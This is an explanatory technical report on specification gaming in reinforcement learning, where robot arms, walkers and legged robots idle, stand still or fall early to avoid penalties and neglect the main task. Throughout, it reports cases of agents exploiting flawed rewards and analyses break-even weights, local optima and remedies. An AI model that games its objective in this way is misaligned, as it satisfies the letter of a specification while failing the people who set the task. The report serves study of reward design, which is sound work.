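# Specification gaming in constrained reinforcement learning: policies that satisfy a cheap constraint term and neglect the main task

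## Rewards, penalties and constraints: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers often build the reward by adding several terms together. One term increases the reward when the agent does the job, and others reduce it for wasted energy, jerky motion, collisions and similar faults. Some agents trained this way learn to avoid the penalties without learning to do the job.

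A simulated robot arm might earn reward for moving a cube to a target and lose reward for effort. Early in training its motions are close to random, so nearly all of them are penalized and hardly any move the cube. Keeping still avoids the penalty, so training can settle on a policy that uses no energy and never moves the cube.

Something very like this seems to have happened in simulations by Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. Their arm had to pull a cube with a tool, and penalties for effort, jerk and abrupt changes of command made up a quarter of the weight in the reward. Two standard algorithms trained on this full reward for two million steps and ended with average rewards of 0.00 and −0.02. The same algorithms reached 0.29 and 0.23 when they learned the task first and the penalties were added afterwards, which shows that much better behaviour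 was possible. Freitag and colleagues give scores for this arm but do not describe how it moved. However, the penalties can only be zero or negative, so an arm that hardly moved would score almost exactly zero. An arm whose task reward cancelled its penalties would get the same score, though it would be odd for that to happen in all three runs. Freitag and colleagues also name "remaining stationary" to save energy as a typical trap for rewards of this kind.

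### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes the state s of its world, which for the arm includes joint angles, joint velocities and the cube's position. It picks an action a, here a list of motor commands, and receives a reward r. The world then moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action.

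A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received now. Discounting therefore works slightly against the cube task, because the arm is penalized for effort immediately and rewarded only later. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return.

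Training changes the policy in many small steps, each intended to increase J. It can stop at a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would have a higher J.

### Adding the terms up

The part of the reward that pays for the main job is the task term, r_task. A part that describes how the agent should do the job is an auxiliary term, r_aux. Freitag and colleagues combine them with a single weight w:

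r = (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_aux

Raising w shifts weight from the main task to how the agent performs it, so the overall size of the reward remains roughly constant. The value of w stays below 1 so that the main task always counts toward the reward.

For the cube tasks, r_aux is the sum of three penalties. The effort penalty is the size of the command vector. The smoothness penalty is the size of the change from one command to the next. The jerk penalty is the size of the change in joint velocity between steps, which physicists would call acceleration. All three carry a minus sign, so the best possible score on each is zero, and a policy gets that score if it sends no commands and the arm does not move.

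An example with invented numbers shows how w can determine which policy scores higher. Suppose a clumsy arm moves the cube, averaging 0.4 per step on the task term and −0.8 on the penalties. Suppose also that the idle policy, which does nothing or almost nothing, scores zero on both terms. At w = 0.25 the clumsy arm scores 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10 and beats the idle policy. At w = 0.5 it scores −0.20 and loses, although neither its behaviour nor the designer's opinion of it has changed. The two policies tie at the break-even weight, w = 1/3.

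In other papers, the sum is r = r_task + w_c·r_aux, with the task term unscaled. The two forms rank policies in the same order when w_c = w/(1 − w), so a w of 0.5 corresponds to a w_c of 1, and a w of 0.25 to a w_c of one third. Weights from papers that use different forms should be converted before they are compared.

Auxiliary terms can add reward as well as deduct it. For a simulated mobile robot, Freitag and colleagues scaled the terms for speed, smooth driving and staying near a planned path to run from −1 to 1. They chose this range to discourage the robot from crashing to end the episode. If the terms had run from −1 to 0, they could only have reduced the reward with each second of driving, and crashing would have stopped the losses.

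### Penalties and thresholds

A penalty subtracts reward in proportion to the unwanted behaviour, so every further reduction increases the reward until the behaviour reaches zero. Often a designer instead wants a quantity to stay below some limit.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine before training but doesn't directly control the resulting collision rate. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the best policy. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable collision rate instead, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

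The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It keeps the reward and adds one or more separate cost functions, each with its own threshold d. For a single cost, the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected return, and J_c is the expected total cost, computed in the same way from costs instead of rewards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this formulation as the standard way to state safety requirements. In its experiments, the cost is 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so d is the maximum average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. If d is 25, a policy that averages 20 unsafe steps and a policy that averages 2 are equally acceptable, and only the task reward separates them.

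They argued for thresholds on the grounds that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A penalty cannot represent that point. They also warned that if a fixed penalty is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything.

Freitag and colleagues, by contrast, favour a continuous trade-off for terms like energy use and smoothness. They argue that these terms have no natural cut-off and that less energy use or jerk is simply better, so a trade-off describes the designer's wishes more faithfully than an arbitrary limit. This seems right for energy. It is less clear for jerk, because one reason they give for reducing it is to avoid damaging the hardware, and damage seems likely to have a threshold.

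The choice between a penalty and a threshold matters for the idle arm, because under a threshold, an arm that already meets its effort limit gains nothing by moving less. The idle policy is therefore optimal in a CMDP only if no other policy within the limit does better at the task. Training may still miss a better policy, because many algorithms for CMDPs turn the threshold back into a penalty. The penalty's weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it complies.

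Researchers use "constraint" for both penalties and limits. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, an earlier version of the work above, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) added a deduction for large actions to a set of control tasks. They called it a "constraint term", and elsewhere a "constraint reward" or "soft constraint". Their formula is r_b + w_c·r_c, where r_c is minus the average size of the action's components, and it contains no limit. By 2026 they had switched to "auxiliary". A term is a penalty, whatever its name, if there is no threshold below which further reductions earn nothing. "Constrained reinforcement learning" strictly means solving a CMDP, but it is also used loosely for any training in which extra terms restrain behaviour, as in the idle arm example.

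### Specification gaming

The idle arm is an example of a wider problem. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call this "reward hacking". Their main example also involves a robot arm, which was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it.

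It helps to have two words for the two objectives involved. The proxy reward is the one used in training. The true reward measures what the designer wanted, whether or not anybody has written it down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

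The paper's example is a cleaning robot and three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it misses some differences between policies but never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together, although the true reward ranks them the other way round. This makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair.

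Skalse and colleagues show that, when the set of policies includes every randomised one, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Practically every hand-written reward fails that test, so the definition is of little use as a warning. Hackability means only that a gain on the proxy can come with a loss on the true reward, and whether training will ever lead to such a loss remains open. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative.

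*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome: a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. Whether an idle arm counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the base policy. It does if the base policy is a crude hand-written controller that usually gets the cube to the target, but it may not if the base policy is an untrained network that flails without moving the cube, because the idle arm does no worse.

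The idle arm differs from most of the famous examples in two ways. First, the designer really does want the low effort that the arm delivers. In the Lego case, the exploited quantity was the height of a block's bottom face, which mattered only as a proxy for stacking. Second, the idle arm has no faulty sensor or misplaced reference point to repair. The agent satisfied a good term at the expense of a more important one.

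The other difference is that the written objective may not be at fault. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That explanation fits an arm whose penalty weight is so high that idling scores best. It does not fit an arm that would score higher by moving the cube but never learns to, because its early attempts all score worse than keeping still. Freitag and colleagues call this second case reward hacking too. The two cases look the same to someone watching the arm, but lowering the weight is the obvious cure for the first, while a better search might fix the second without changing the weight.

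### Algorithms and test environments

Most experiments on this problem use a handful of algorithms, several of which rely on the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate Q for every action on a finite list, such as the buttons of a video game, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

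Motor commands vary continuously, so an algorithm can't evaluate every possible action one by one. Robot learning usually uses two networks instead. The critic estimates how good actions or states are. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that score well under the critic's estimates.

DQN and the actor-critic algorithms TD3 and SAC store past steps in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly during training. This is off-policy learning, because older versions of the policy chose many of the stored actions. Freitag and colleagues' buffer holds a million steps. Bista (2026) describes replay in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* as one of the techniques that made training with neural networks stable.

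TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating value. SAC (soft actor-critic) does the same and also rewards the policy for acting randomly, which keeps it exploring. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gathers fresh steps with the current policy, limits how far any one update can move that policy, and then discards the steps instead of storing them in a replay buffer.

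Three collections of simulated tasks come up repeatedly.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of tasks in which simple bodies balance, swim, reach or run. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and episodes last 1,000 steps. *V-Simba* (2026) still describes the suite as a standard benchmark. Tassa and colleagues found it "surprisingly easy" to write tasks that agents could solve by unexpected strategies, so they ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the designs until none looked exploitable. Adding an effort penalty later changes the reward that they checked in this way.

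ManiSkill3 (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) simulates robot manipulation, including the cube tasks. It runs many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor, which cuts some training runs from hours to minutes.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym that follows the CMDP pattern. Robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes, and the environment reports the cost of touching hazards separately from the reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that the reward in the goal tasks depends on the robot's movement relative to the goal, so a robot that moves away from it can finish with a negative total. A robot that stays at its starting point finishes with about zero.

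## Why the easy term wins

The idle policy scores zero on both the task term and the penalties, so its total is zero whatever the weight. A policy that moves does better only if its task reward exceeds its penalties, and hardly any policy achieves this early in training.

### The break-even weight rises with skill

Suppose a competent arm averages 0.9 per step on the task term and −0.4 on the auxiliary term. Under the weighted sum (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_aux, it beats the idle policy if

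0.9 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w > 0

which means that w must be below 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. In general, a policy that earns T on the task and loses P in penalties breaks even at w = T/(T + P).

Partway through training, the same arm might average 0.1 on the task and −0.6 on the auxiliary term, because clumsy motion takes a lot of effort and seldom moves the cube. Its break-even weight is then 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. An untrained arm that flails without moving the cube scores 0 on the task, so its break-even weight is zero, and any positive weight on the auxiliary term makes flailing score worse than doing nothing.

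| Policy | Task term | Auxiliary term | Break-even w | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Half-trained | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.25 | −0.46 |
| Competent | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.25 | −0.14 |

With w = 0.5, the competent policy scores 0.25 and idling scores 0, so a designer who considers only the fully trained arm could reasonably choose that weight. But to reach the competent policy, the arm has to pass through policies that score −0.40 and −0.25, both worse than idling.

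When driving risks a crash, whether it earns more reward than staying parked depends on how often the learner succeeds. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Any reward function that ranks success above parking and parking above a crash has a success rate at which driving and parking are worth the same on average. If success is worth 10, a crash −90 and parking 0, that rate is 90%. A learner that succeeds on 80% of its trips averages −10 per trip and should stay parked, while one that succeeds on 95% averages +5 and should drive.

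Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a severe collision penalty can leave a learner in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". They point out that whether a given penalty weight prevents crashes without also preventing driving depends on how well the current policy drives. Seven of the nine published reward functions they checked erred in the other direction, giving a higher total reward to a trip that crashed halfway than to staying parked.

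### A bad optimum and a local optimum

When w is above 0.69, idling earns more reward than the competent arm. If no gentler policy does better, idling is the optimal policy for the reward as written. The problem is then in the reward, and more training or a better algorithm will only make the learner more likely to idle.

At weights between 0.14 and 0.69, doing the task scores higher than idling, but a half-trained arm scores lower. That doesn't by itself make the arm stop moving, because training compares a policy with slightly different versions of itself. The half-trained arm can raise its score either by moving the cube more often or by moving less. If moving less is the easier improvement, the arm drifts towards stillness. Once it is nearly still, a slightly larger movement takes more effort and still fails to shift the cube, so no small change raises the score and the arm has reached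 a local optimum. A weight below 0.14 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the untrained arm scores worse than idling at any weight above zero.

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues plotted such a trap in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), using a problem small enough to plot completely. A motor at the pivot of a pendulum applies a torque equal to θ times the pendulum's angle from upright, so θ is the policy's only parameter. The cost at each step is the squared angle plus w times the squared torque. They averaged the total cost over ten starting angles, with 200 steps in each run.

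The plot has two valleys. The deeper one is near θ = −0.1, where the motor pushes back towards upright just hard enough to overcome gravity. The other is near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the motor does nothing. A learner that follows the slope ends up in whichever valley it starts in. Raising w makes the valleys closer in depth relative to their surroundings, so even a method that samples widely becomes more likely to settle in the wrong one. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare the idle valley to a simulated humanoid resting on the ground, which they say too large an effort cost can easily produce.

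Strictly, only the bad optimum is a fault of the specification, since at w = 0.5 the reward in the table is already higher for the competent arm than for the idle one. Freitag and colleagues call both failures reward hacking. Knox and colleagues reserve the term for undesirable behaviour that increases the total reward, and they dislike it even then because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function.

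The two failures need different remedies, and that matters more than what they are called. If the optimum itself is bad, a designer can lower the penalty's weight, increase the task reward, or replace the penalty with a threshold. If the learner is stuck in a local optimum, it can escape without a change to the final reward, for instance if the designer introduces the penalties later in training.

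### Telling them apart

One test that takes relatively little work is to train a policy on the task term alone, score its behaviour under the full reward, and compare the result with the idle policy's score. If the task-trained policy scores higher, idling is not the optimum, and training on the full reward failed to find a better policy.

Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give an earlier form of this test for a helicopter that flies worse under a learned controller than under a human pilot. If the controller also flies badly in simulation, the simulator isn't the cause, and Ng scores the pilot's flying with the cost function used in training. If the pilot's cost is lower than the controller's, the learning algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher even though the pilot flies better, the cost function is wrong.

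If the task-trained policy loses to idling, the result is harder to interpret, because nothing in its training discouraged wasteful motion. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) reports that policies trained on standard control tasks often choose the most extreme commands available. Suppose the task-trained arm matches the competent arm's 0.9 on the task but loses 1.2 in penalties. Its break-even weight is 0.43, so at w = 0.5 it loses to idling, although the gentler arm in the table would beat idling. The sensible next step is to continue training the same policy under the full reward and compare again.

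Freitag and colleagues in effect run this longer version with their curriculum. On the tool-pulling task, SAC scored much higher under the same final reward when it learned the task first, so without the curriculum it was stuck in a local optimum.

Freitag and colleagues also describe a reward that seems to have had a bad optimum. Their mobile robot receives a bonus of 10 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. In one version they placed this bonus inside the task term, so at w = 0.5 it shrank to 5. At that weight, the terms for speed, smooth driving and staying near the path could add up to 0.75 per step, so seven perfect steps earned more than reaching the goal. SAC learned the task poorly even with the curriculum, and they concluded that optimising only the auxiliary terms had become the better policy. They therefore kept the bonus at its full value. At w = 0.5, 14 perfect steps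 still earn more than the full bonus, so the fix probably relies on it being hard to drive perfectly for long without arriving.

The test can also fail at its first step, if the agent can't learn the task even without penalties. Freitag and colleagues had a group of such tasks in their 2024 experiments on the control suite, and postponing the penalty made no difference on those tasks.

### Why the penalty is learned first

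An effort penalty gives feedback at every step, and sending smaller commands reduces it in every state. The task term often gives a reward only after a long chain of correct actions. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row and a random policy gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, the agent learns only from the effort penalty.

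*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) mathematically analyzes learning when an objective has several components. In its simplest example, an agent faces one of two situations and must choose the right action for each. The components are the agent's chances of success in the two situations. The learning signal for a component with success rate J is proportional to J(1 − J), because the agent learns only from successes that its own policy produces. This factor is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%.

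The two situations also share a parameter, and a change that helps one hurts the other. The resulting rates of improvement are:

rate of J₁ = 2·J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

rate of J₂ = 2·J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

With J₁ at 0.1 and J₂ at 0.4, J₁ changes at a rate of about −0.005 and J₂ at about +0.094, so the weaker component gets worse while the stronger one improves. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. Once the stronger component is nearly perfect, the weaker one can be so close to zero that learning almost stops. These plateaus disappeared when the agent chose actions uniformly at random instead of with the current policy.

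Their components are separate situations, whereas a penalty and a task reward apply to the same action. Their plateaus are also temporary, while an idle policy may stay stuck permanently. Still, the factor J(1 − J) applies fairly directly to a rare task reward, while an effort penalty provides a learning signal even before the policy has any successes.

The shape of the penalty matters too. Seyde and colleagues review a result from optimal control, the mathematical study of how best to steer a system. Let b be the future reward gained per unit of push. If the penalty for an action a is its absolute size |a|, the best action is exactly zero whenever b lies between −1 and 1. If the penalty is a², the best action is b/2, up to the motor's limit, so a small benefit still justifies a small push. A learner that has never succeeded will usually estimate b as close to zero. Under an absolute-value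 penalty, the best action according to that estimate is to send no command. Freitag and colleagues use absolute-value effort penalties.

A squared penalty can still mislead a learner, as in the standard problem Continuous Mountain Car. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. It receives 100 for reaching the flag and loses 0.1 × a² per step for an acceleration a between −1 and 1. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so even a car that accelerates fully on every step loses at most 100, and any car that reaches the flag before the last step scores above zero. Until the car reaches the flag, the learner scores best by not accelerating. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, call this a deceptive reward.

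Colas and colleagues tested DDPG, the forerunner of TD3, in 1,000 trials of up to 50,000 steps for each setting. It reached the flag in 22% of trials with random noise added to its actions, and in 42% with noise added to the network's parameters instead. A search that tried varied policies and ignored the reward reached the flag in about 3,800 steps on average, often while its policies were still essentially random. They conclude that the problem is simple for an algorithm that is not misled by the reward.

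The comparison is imperfect because the reward-blind search, like parameter noise, varied whole policies. This may explain part of the search's advantage, but not all of it, since DDPG with parameter noise still failed in more than half of its trials.

Discounting makes the car's problem harder. At γ = 0.99, the value Colas and colleagues used, a car that takes 300 steps at full throttle has a discounted return of about −4.6, although its undiscounted rewards sum to +70. At full throttle, the discounted return becomes negative if the trip takes more than about 240 steps. The test described earlier should therefore use the same discount factor as the training. Otherwise, a problem created by discounting may be mistaken for a search problem.

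A penalty that the agent cannot avoid by idling has a very different effect. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes a mountain car that loses 1 unit of reward at every step until it reaches the goal, however hard it accelerates. The car can reduce that loss only by arriving sooner. Sending the car back to its start at random times, tested as a way to help it explore, made little difference with this penalty, because every step already gave the learner a useful signal and exploration no longer limited learning.

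### Smaller actions mean less exploration

An effort penalty also reduces the variety of the agent's experience. Many policies choose each command at random from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average squared command is then

E[a²] = μ² + σ²

so the penalty falls when the mean moves towards zero and also when the curve narrows. Even a policy with μ = 0 can improve its score by becoming less random, yet that randomness is how it would discover the task.

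TD3 adds noise from outside the policy, so the penalty cannot shrink it, but the noise alone produces little net push. Freitag and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1 for their arms, where a full command is 1. If the policy sends zero, 100 steps of independent noise typically add up to a net push of about 0.1 × √100 = 1, as much as a single step at full command. A steady full command would add up to 100 over the same period. SAC's extra reward for randomness should resist the narrowing, but SAC still failed on the tool-pulling task.

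Seyde and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which actions a policy could choose. They compared a Gaussian policy with a "bang-bang" policy, which could send only the largest positive or negative command, and a "bang-off-bang" policy, which could also send zero. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and running on four.

Seyde and colleagues compared Gaussian, bang-off-bang and bang-bang policies, which did about equally well when task rewards were frequent and there was no added action penalty. When they made the task reward sparse and penalized large actions, only the bang-bang policy solved the tasks, and the other two policies' returns settled at zero. The bang-bang policy can only act at full strength, so it couldn't reduce the penalty by acting less, and the penalty had no effect on how widely it explored.

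This is good evidence that shrinking actions, and not just sparse rewards, can stop a policy from learning. With sparse rewards alone, all three policies reached similar final performance on the pole and walking tasks. But the bang-bang policy is a poor final choice for a robot that should move gently. It had no small command to hold a position, so it kept incurring the action penalty after it had solved the task.

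*Growing Q-Networks* (2024) describes a method that starts with a few coarse actions and adds finer ones during training, intended to combine the benefits of both. Its experiments add action penalties to control-suite tasks to make exploration harder, and coarse actions helped early exploration more with those penalties than without them.

### When ending the episode is the cheapest option

So far, idling has been the cheapest behaviour. If a crash or a fall ends the episode, failing quickly can be a serious competitor.

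Suppose a two-legged robot early in training receives an average net reward of −0.5 per step because its penalties exceed the little it earns on the task. It loses 500 if it staggers through all 1,000 steps of an episode, but only 10 if it falls at step 20 and ends the episode. Discounting narrows the gap, but at γ = 0.99 the losses are still about 50 and 9. A robot that could stand without effort would lose nothing, but many bodies need constant effort to stay upright, so falling early may be the best policy available to them.

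Falling gives a higher return because the algorithm counts everything after the fall as zero, and zero is better than −0.5. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates this effect in a test with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end episodes early therefore does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, whatever else it has learned.

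Researchers have studied this problem particularly in imitation learning, where an algorithm learns a reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and traces them to rewards that are always positive or always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) removes the advantage of ending an episode early by learning a reward for the state after the end, as if the agent stayed there forever. In the robot example, a reward of −0.5 per step after a fall would bring the total discounted penalty to 50 whether the robot fell at step 20 or kept going, so falling would not reduce the penalty.

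Robot designers often add a survival bonus for each step that the robot stays upright. With a bonus of 1 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that staggers to the end and loses 0.5 per step to penalties finishes with 500. One that incurs the same penalties but falls at step 20 finishes with 10. The bonus removes the incentive to fall early, but a robot that stands still and incurs no penalties finishes with 1,000.

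The bonus increases the reward a robot loses when it falls. A robot that gives up standing to try walking and falls at step 20 now loses 990, up from 10 before the bonus. A robot that has learned to stand therefore has a much stronger reason not to try walking, unless the task term adds enough reward to offset the risk. Standing earns 500 more than staggering with or without the bonus, because both robots last the full episode and collect the same extra amount.

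Hämäläinen and colleagues found that ending pendulum runs early replaced one trap with another. They ended each run when the pendulum moved more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) from upright. This removed the valley in which the pendulum hung down with the motor off, because the pendulum could no longer stay in that position. But because every step had a cost, a new valley appeared near θ = 0.5, where the motor drove the pendulum past the limit to end the run. Adding a survival bonus removed that valley too. They argue that earlier work had not emphasized enough the danger of combining early termination with negative rewards.

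Hämäläinen and colleagues also tried rewards that are never negative, replacing the squared angle and torque with e^(−α²) and e^(−τ²), where α is the angle and τ the torque. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the agent gains nothing by ending an episode early, and there is no bonus to tune. But idling still earns the full effort reward, and they note that an agent could exploit this form by attending to only some of its terms. The termination rule prevents this in the pendulum task because an idle pendulum soon falls past the limit, but a robot that can stand still safely would keep earning the effort reward.

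Their evidence for larger bodies is less direct. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the landscape around a trained policy for a simulated humanoid, and those slices had fewer local optima with early termination. The policy had more than two million parameters, so a slice can easily miss local optima that lie in other directions.

Survival bonuses are still used. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) gives a simulated rat 0.2 per step for staying up and up to 0.8 more for matching a target speed. The paper describes the bonus as discouraging early termination without shaping behaviour. This seems fair for the moving tasks, where the reward has no effort penalty that the rat could avoid by standing still. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant survival reward to a reward for following commands and a regularization term, partly to keep the total positive. The survival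 reward can stop a robot from falling on purpose, but if the regularization term penalizes movement, only the reward for following commands encourages walking.

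## Recorded cases in walking, navigation and control

For most of the cases below, researchers described the idle agent's behavior but did not report its score. Nearly all the cases involve legged agents. Often the agent idled mainly because it was rewarded just for staying upright, and the effort penalty contributed little or nothing.

### Standing still

Walker2D is a simulated two-legged body. In the PyBullet simulator, it is rewarded for moving forward and penalized for motor effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. It also receives a survival bonus on every step until it falls, for up to 1,000 steps. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained it using TD3 with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and averaged ten runs for each. They scored all the policies without the bonus, so a larger bonus could not inflate the result.

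The default bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. With a bonus of 5, the body balanced but never took a step. With no bonus, it fell forward, and a basic walking gait became too hard to discover. Reda and colleagues call both failures local minima, which this report calls local optima.

Another of their results supports the diagnosis for the bonus of 5. Walker2D averages 2,459 per episode with the default bonus. At most 1,000 of that can be bonus, so walking must bring in at least 1,459 after penalties. With a bonus of 5, a walker that stayed up for the whole episode would collect about 6,460, against about 5,000 for standing still, so standing is not the best policy available.

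But standing still is a very good policy for a learner that keeps falling. If reward builds up evenly, a walker has to last about 770 steps to match a full episode of standing with the larger bonus, compared with about 410 with a bonus of 1. Discounting at γ = 0.99, the value they used, shortens these to roughly 150 and 50 steps, but the larger bonus then requires a walk almost three times as long.

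Survival bonuses were already known to leave certain algorithms stuck in some cases, and Reda and colleagues cite Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) and Henderson and colleagues (2018) on this point.

Standing also becomes easier to learn if the policy sets target joint angles instead of torques. A low-level controller then supplies the torque:

τ = −k_p·(q − q̄) − k_d·q̇

q is the joint's angle, q̄ the target, q̇ the joint's speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. A policy that sends the same well-chosen targets at every step holds a pose and receives the bonus. Reda and colleagues found this setup more prone to the standing trap than direct torque control, especially on Walker2D. They therefore started Walker2D from a wider range of joint angles for the first 180,000 steps, then returned to the normal starting pose. One fixed set of targets presumably cannot keep the body steady from so many starting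 positions, but they did not test this change separately.

A competition provides a similar case with more revealing numbers. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe a 2018 contest to make a simulated human with a prosthetic leg walk at a commanded velocity. The final-round reward at each step was

10 − (velocity error)² − 0.001 × (sum of squared muscle activations)

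An episode lasted 1,000 steps unless the model fell. The target speed started at 1.25 m/s and changed a few times along the way.

The velocity error is the task term, although it appears in the formula as a deduction. The auxiliary term is muscle effort. Fully tensing all 19 muscles deducts only 0.019 per step, so saving effort can hardly explain why a policy would stand still. A likelier reason is the 10 points per step, which work as a survival bonus. At a target of 1.25 m/s, a policy that stands still loses 1.56 points per step and keeps 8.44, or 84% of the maximum.

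Mattias Ljungström, who finished fourth, blamed the low penalty on not moving for agents that were "satisfied with standing still". Ljungström multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, which gave standing still a slightly negative reward at the starting speed. At target speeds below about 1.1 m/s, standing still would still have earned some reward, though far less than walking.

Two other teams changed the training reward but did not mention agents that stood still. The third-placed team subtracted 8 from the reward and divided the result by 10, because rewards that were always positive had slowed learning. The sixth-placed team trained for seven hours on 1 − |v_target − v|²/|v_target|², where v is the model's velocity. It then switched to a reward of −1 for any step that scored below 9.5 under the contest formula, and up to 1 for better steps.

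The table gives the reward per step at 1.25 m/s, ignoring muscle effort and any other shaping terms. The last column shows how long a model would have to walk at exactly the right speed before falling in order to collect as much undiscounted reward as it would from standing for 1,000 steps.

| Training reward | Standing still | Exact speed | Steps needed to match standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest formula | 8.44 | 10 | 844 |
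| Third place | 0.04 | 0.2 | 219 |
| Fourth place (Ljungström) | −2 | 10 | 1 |
| Sixth place, first stage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sixth place, second stage | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting a constant helps only because falling ends the episode. Otherwise every policy would lose the same amount.

Standing still was a local optimum in this contest. The ten best teams all scored above 9,800, while standing still throughout would have earned about 8,400 if the target speed had stayed at 1.25 m/s. But a controller still in development could easily score no higher than one that stood still. At one stage, the sixth-placed team's controller averaged 8,355 and fell in 36% of trials. Adding the new training rewards raised its average to 9,098 and cut falls to 21%. Kidziński and colleagues report no such comparison for Ljungström's change.

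### Stopping before hard ground

A robot that walks well on easy ground may still stop at a gap or a row of stepping stones. In *DTC*, Jenelten, He and colleagues (2024) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow a planner that computes where its feet should land. They rewarded the robot for following the plan and penalized it for scuffing its feet and using joint power, among other things. An episode ended if the robot's body touched the terrain.

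Jenelten and colleagues describe hesitation on difficult terrain as common in reinforcement learning for legged robots. Most agents try the task and fail, while a few get more reward on average by "refusing to act". The researchers call this a local optimum and attribute it to insufficient exploration.

The remedy was a consistency term that subtracts reward in proportion to how much each new plan differs from the previous one, in both the body's path and the footholds. A robot that carries out its plan ends up roughly at the planned position, so the next plan continues the previous one. If the robot hesitates, the planner has to start again from a different position, the plans differ more, and the robot loses reward.

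The finished robot crossed four consecutive 0.6-metre gaps in all four real-world attempts, so it could learn the task. But it was trained with the consistency term, so its success doesn't establish that crossing would have earned more than refusing to cross under the original reward. Jenelten and colleagues give no scores for the two behaviours, and "local optimum" is their diagnosis rather than a measured result.

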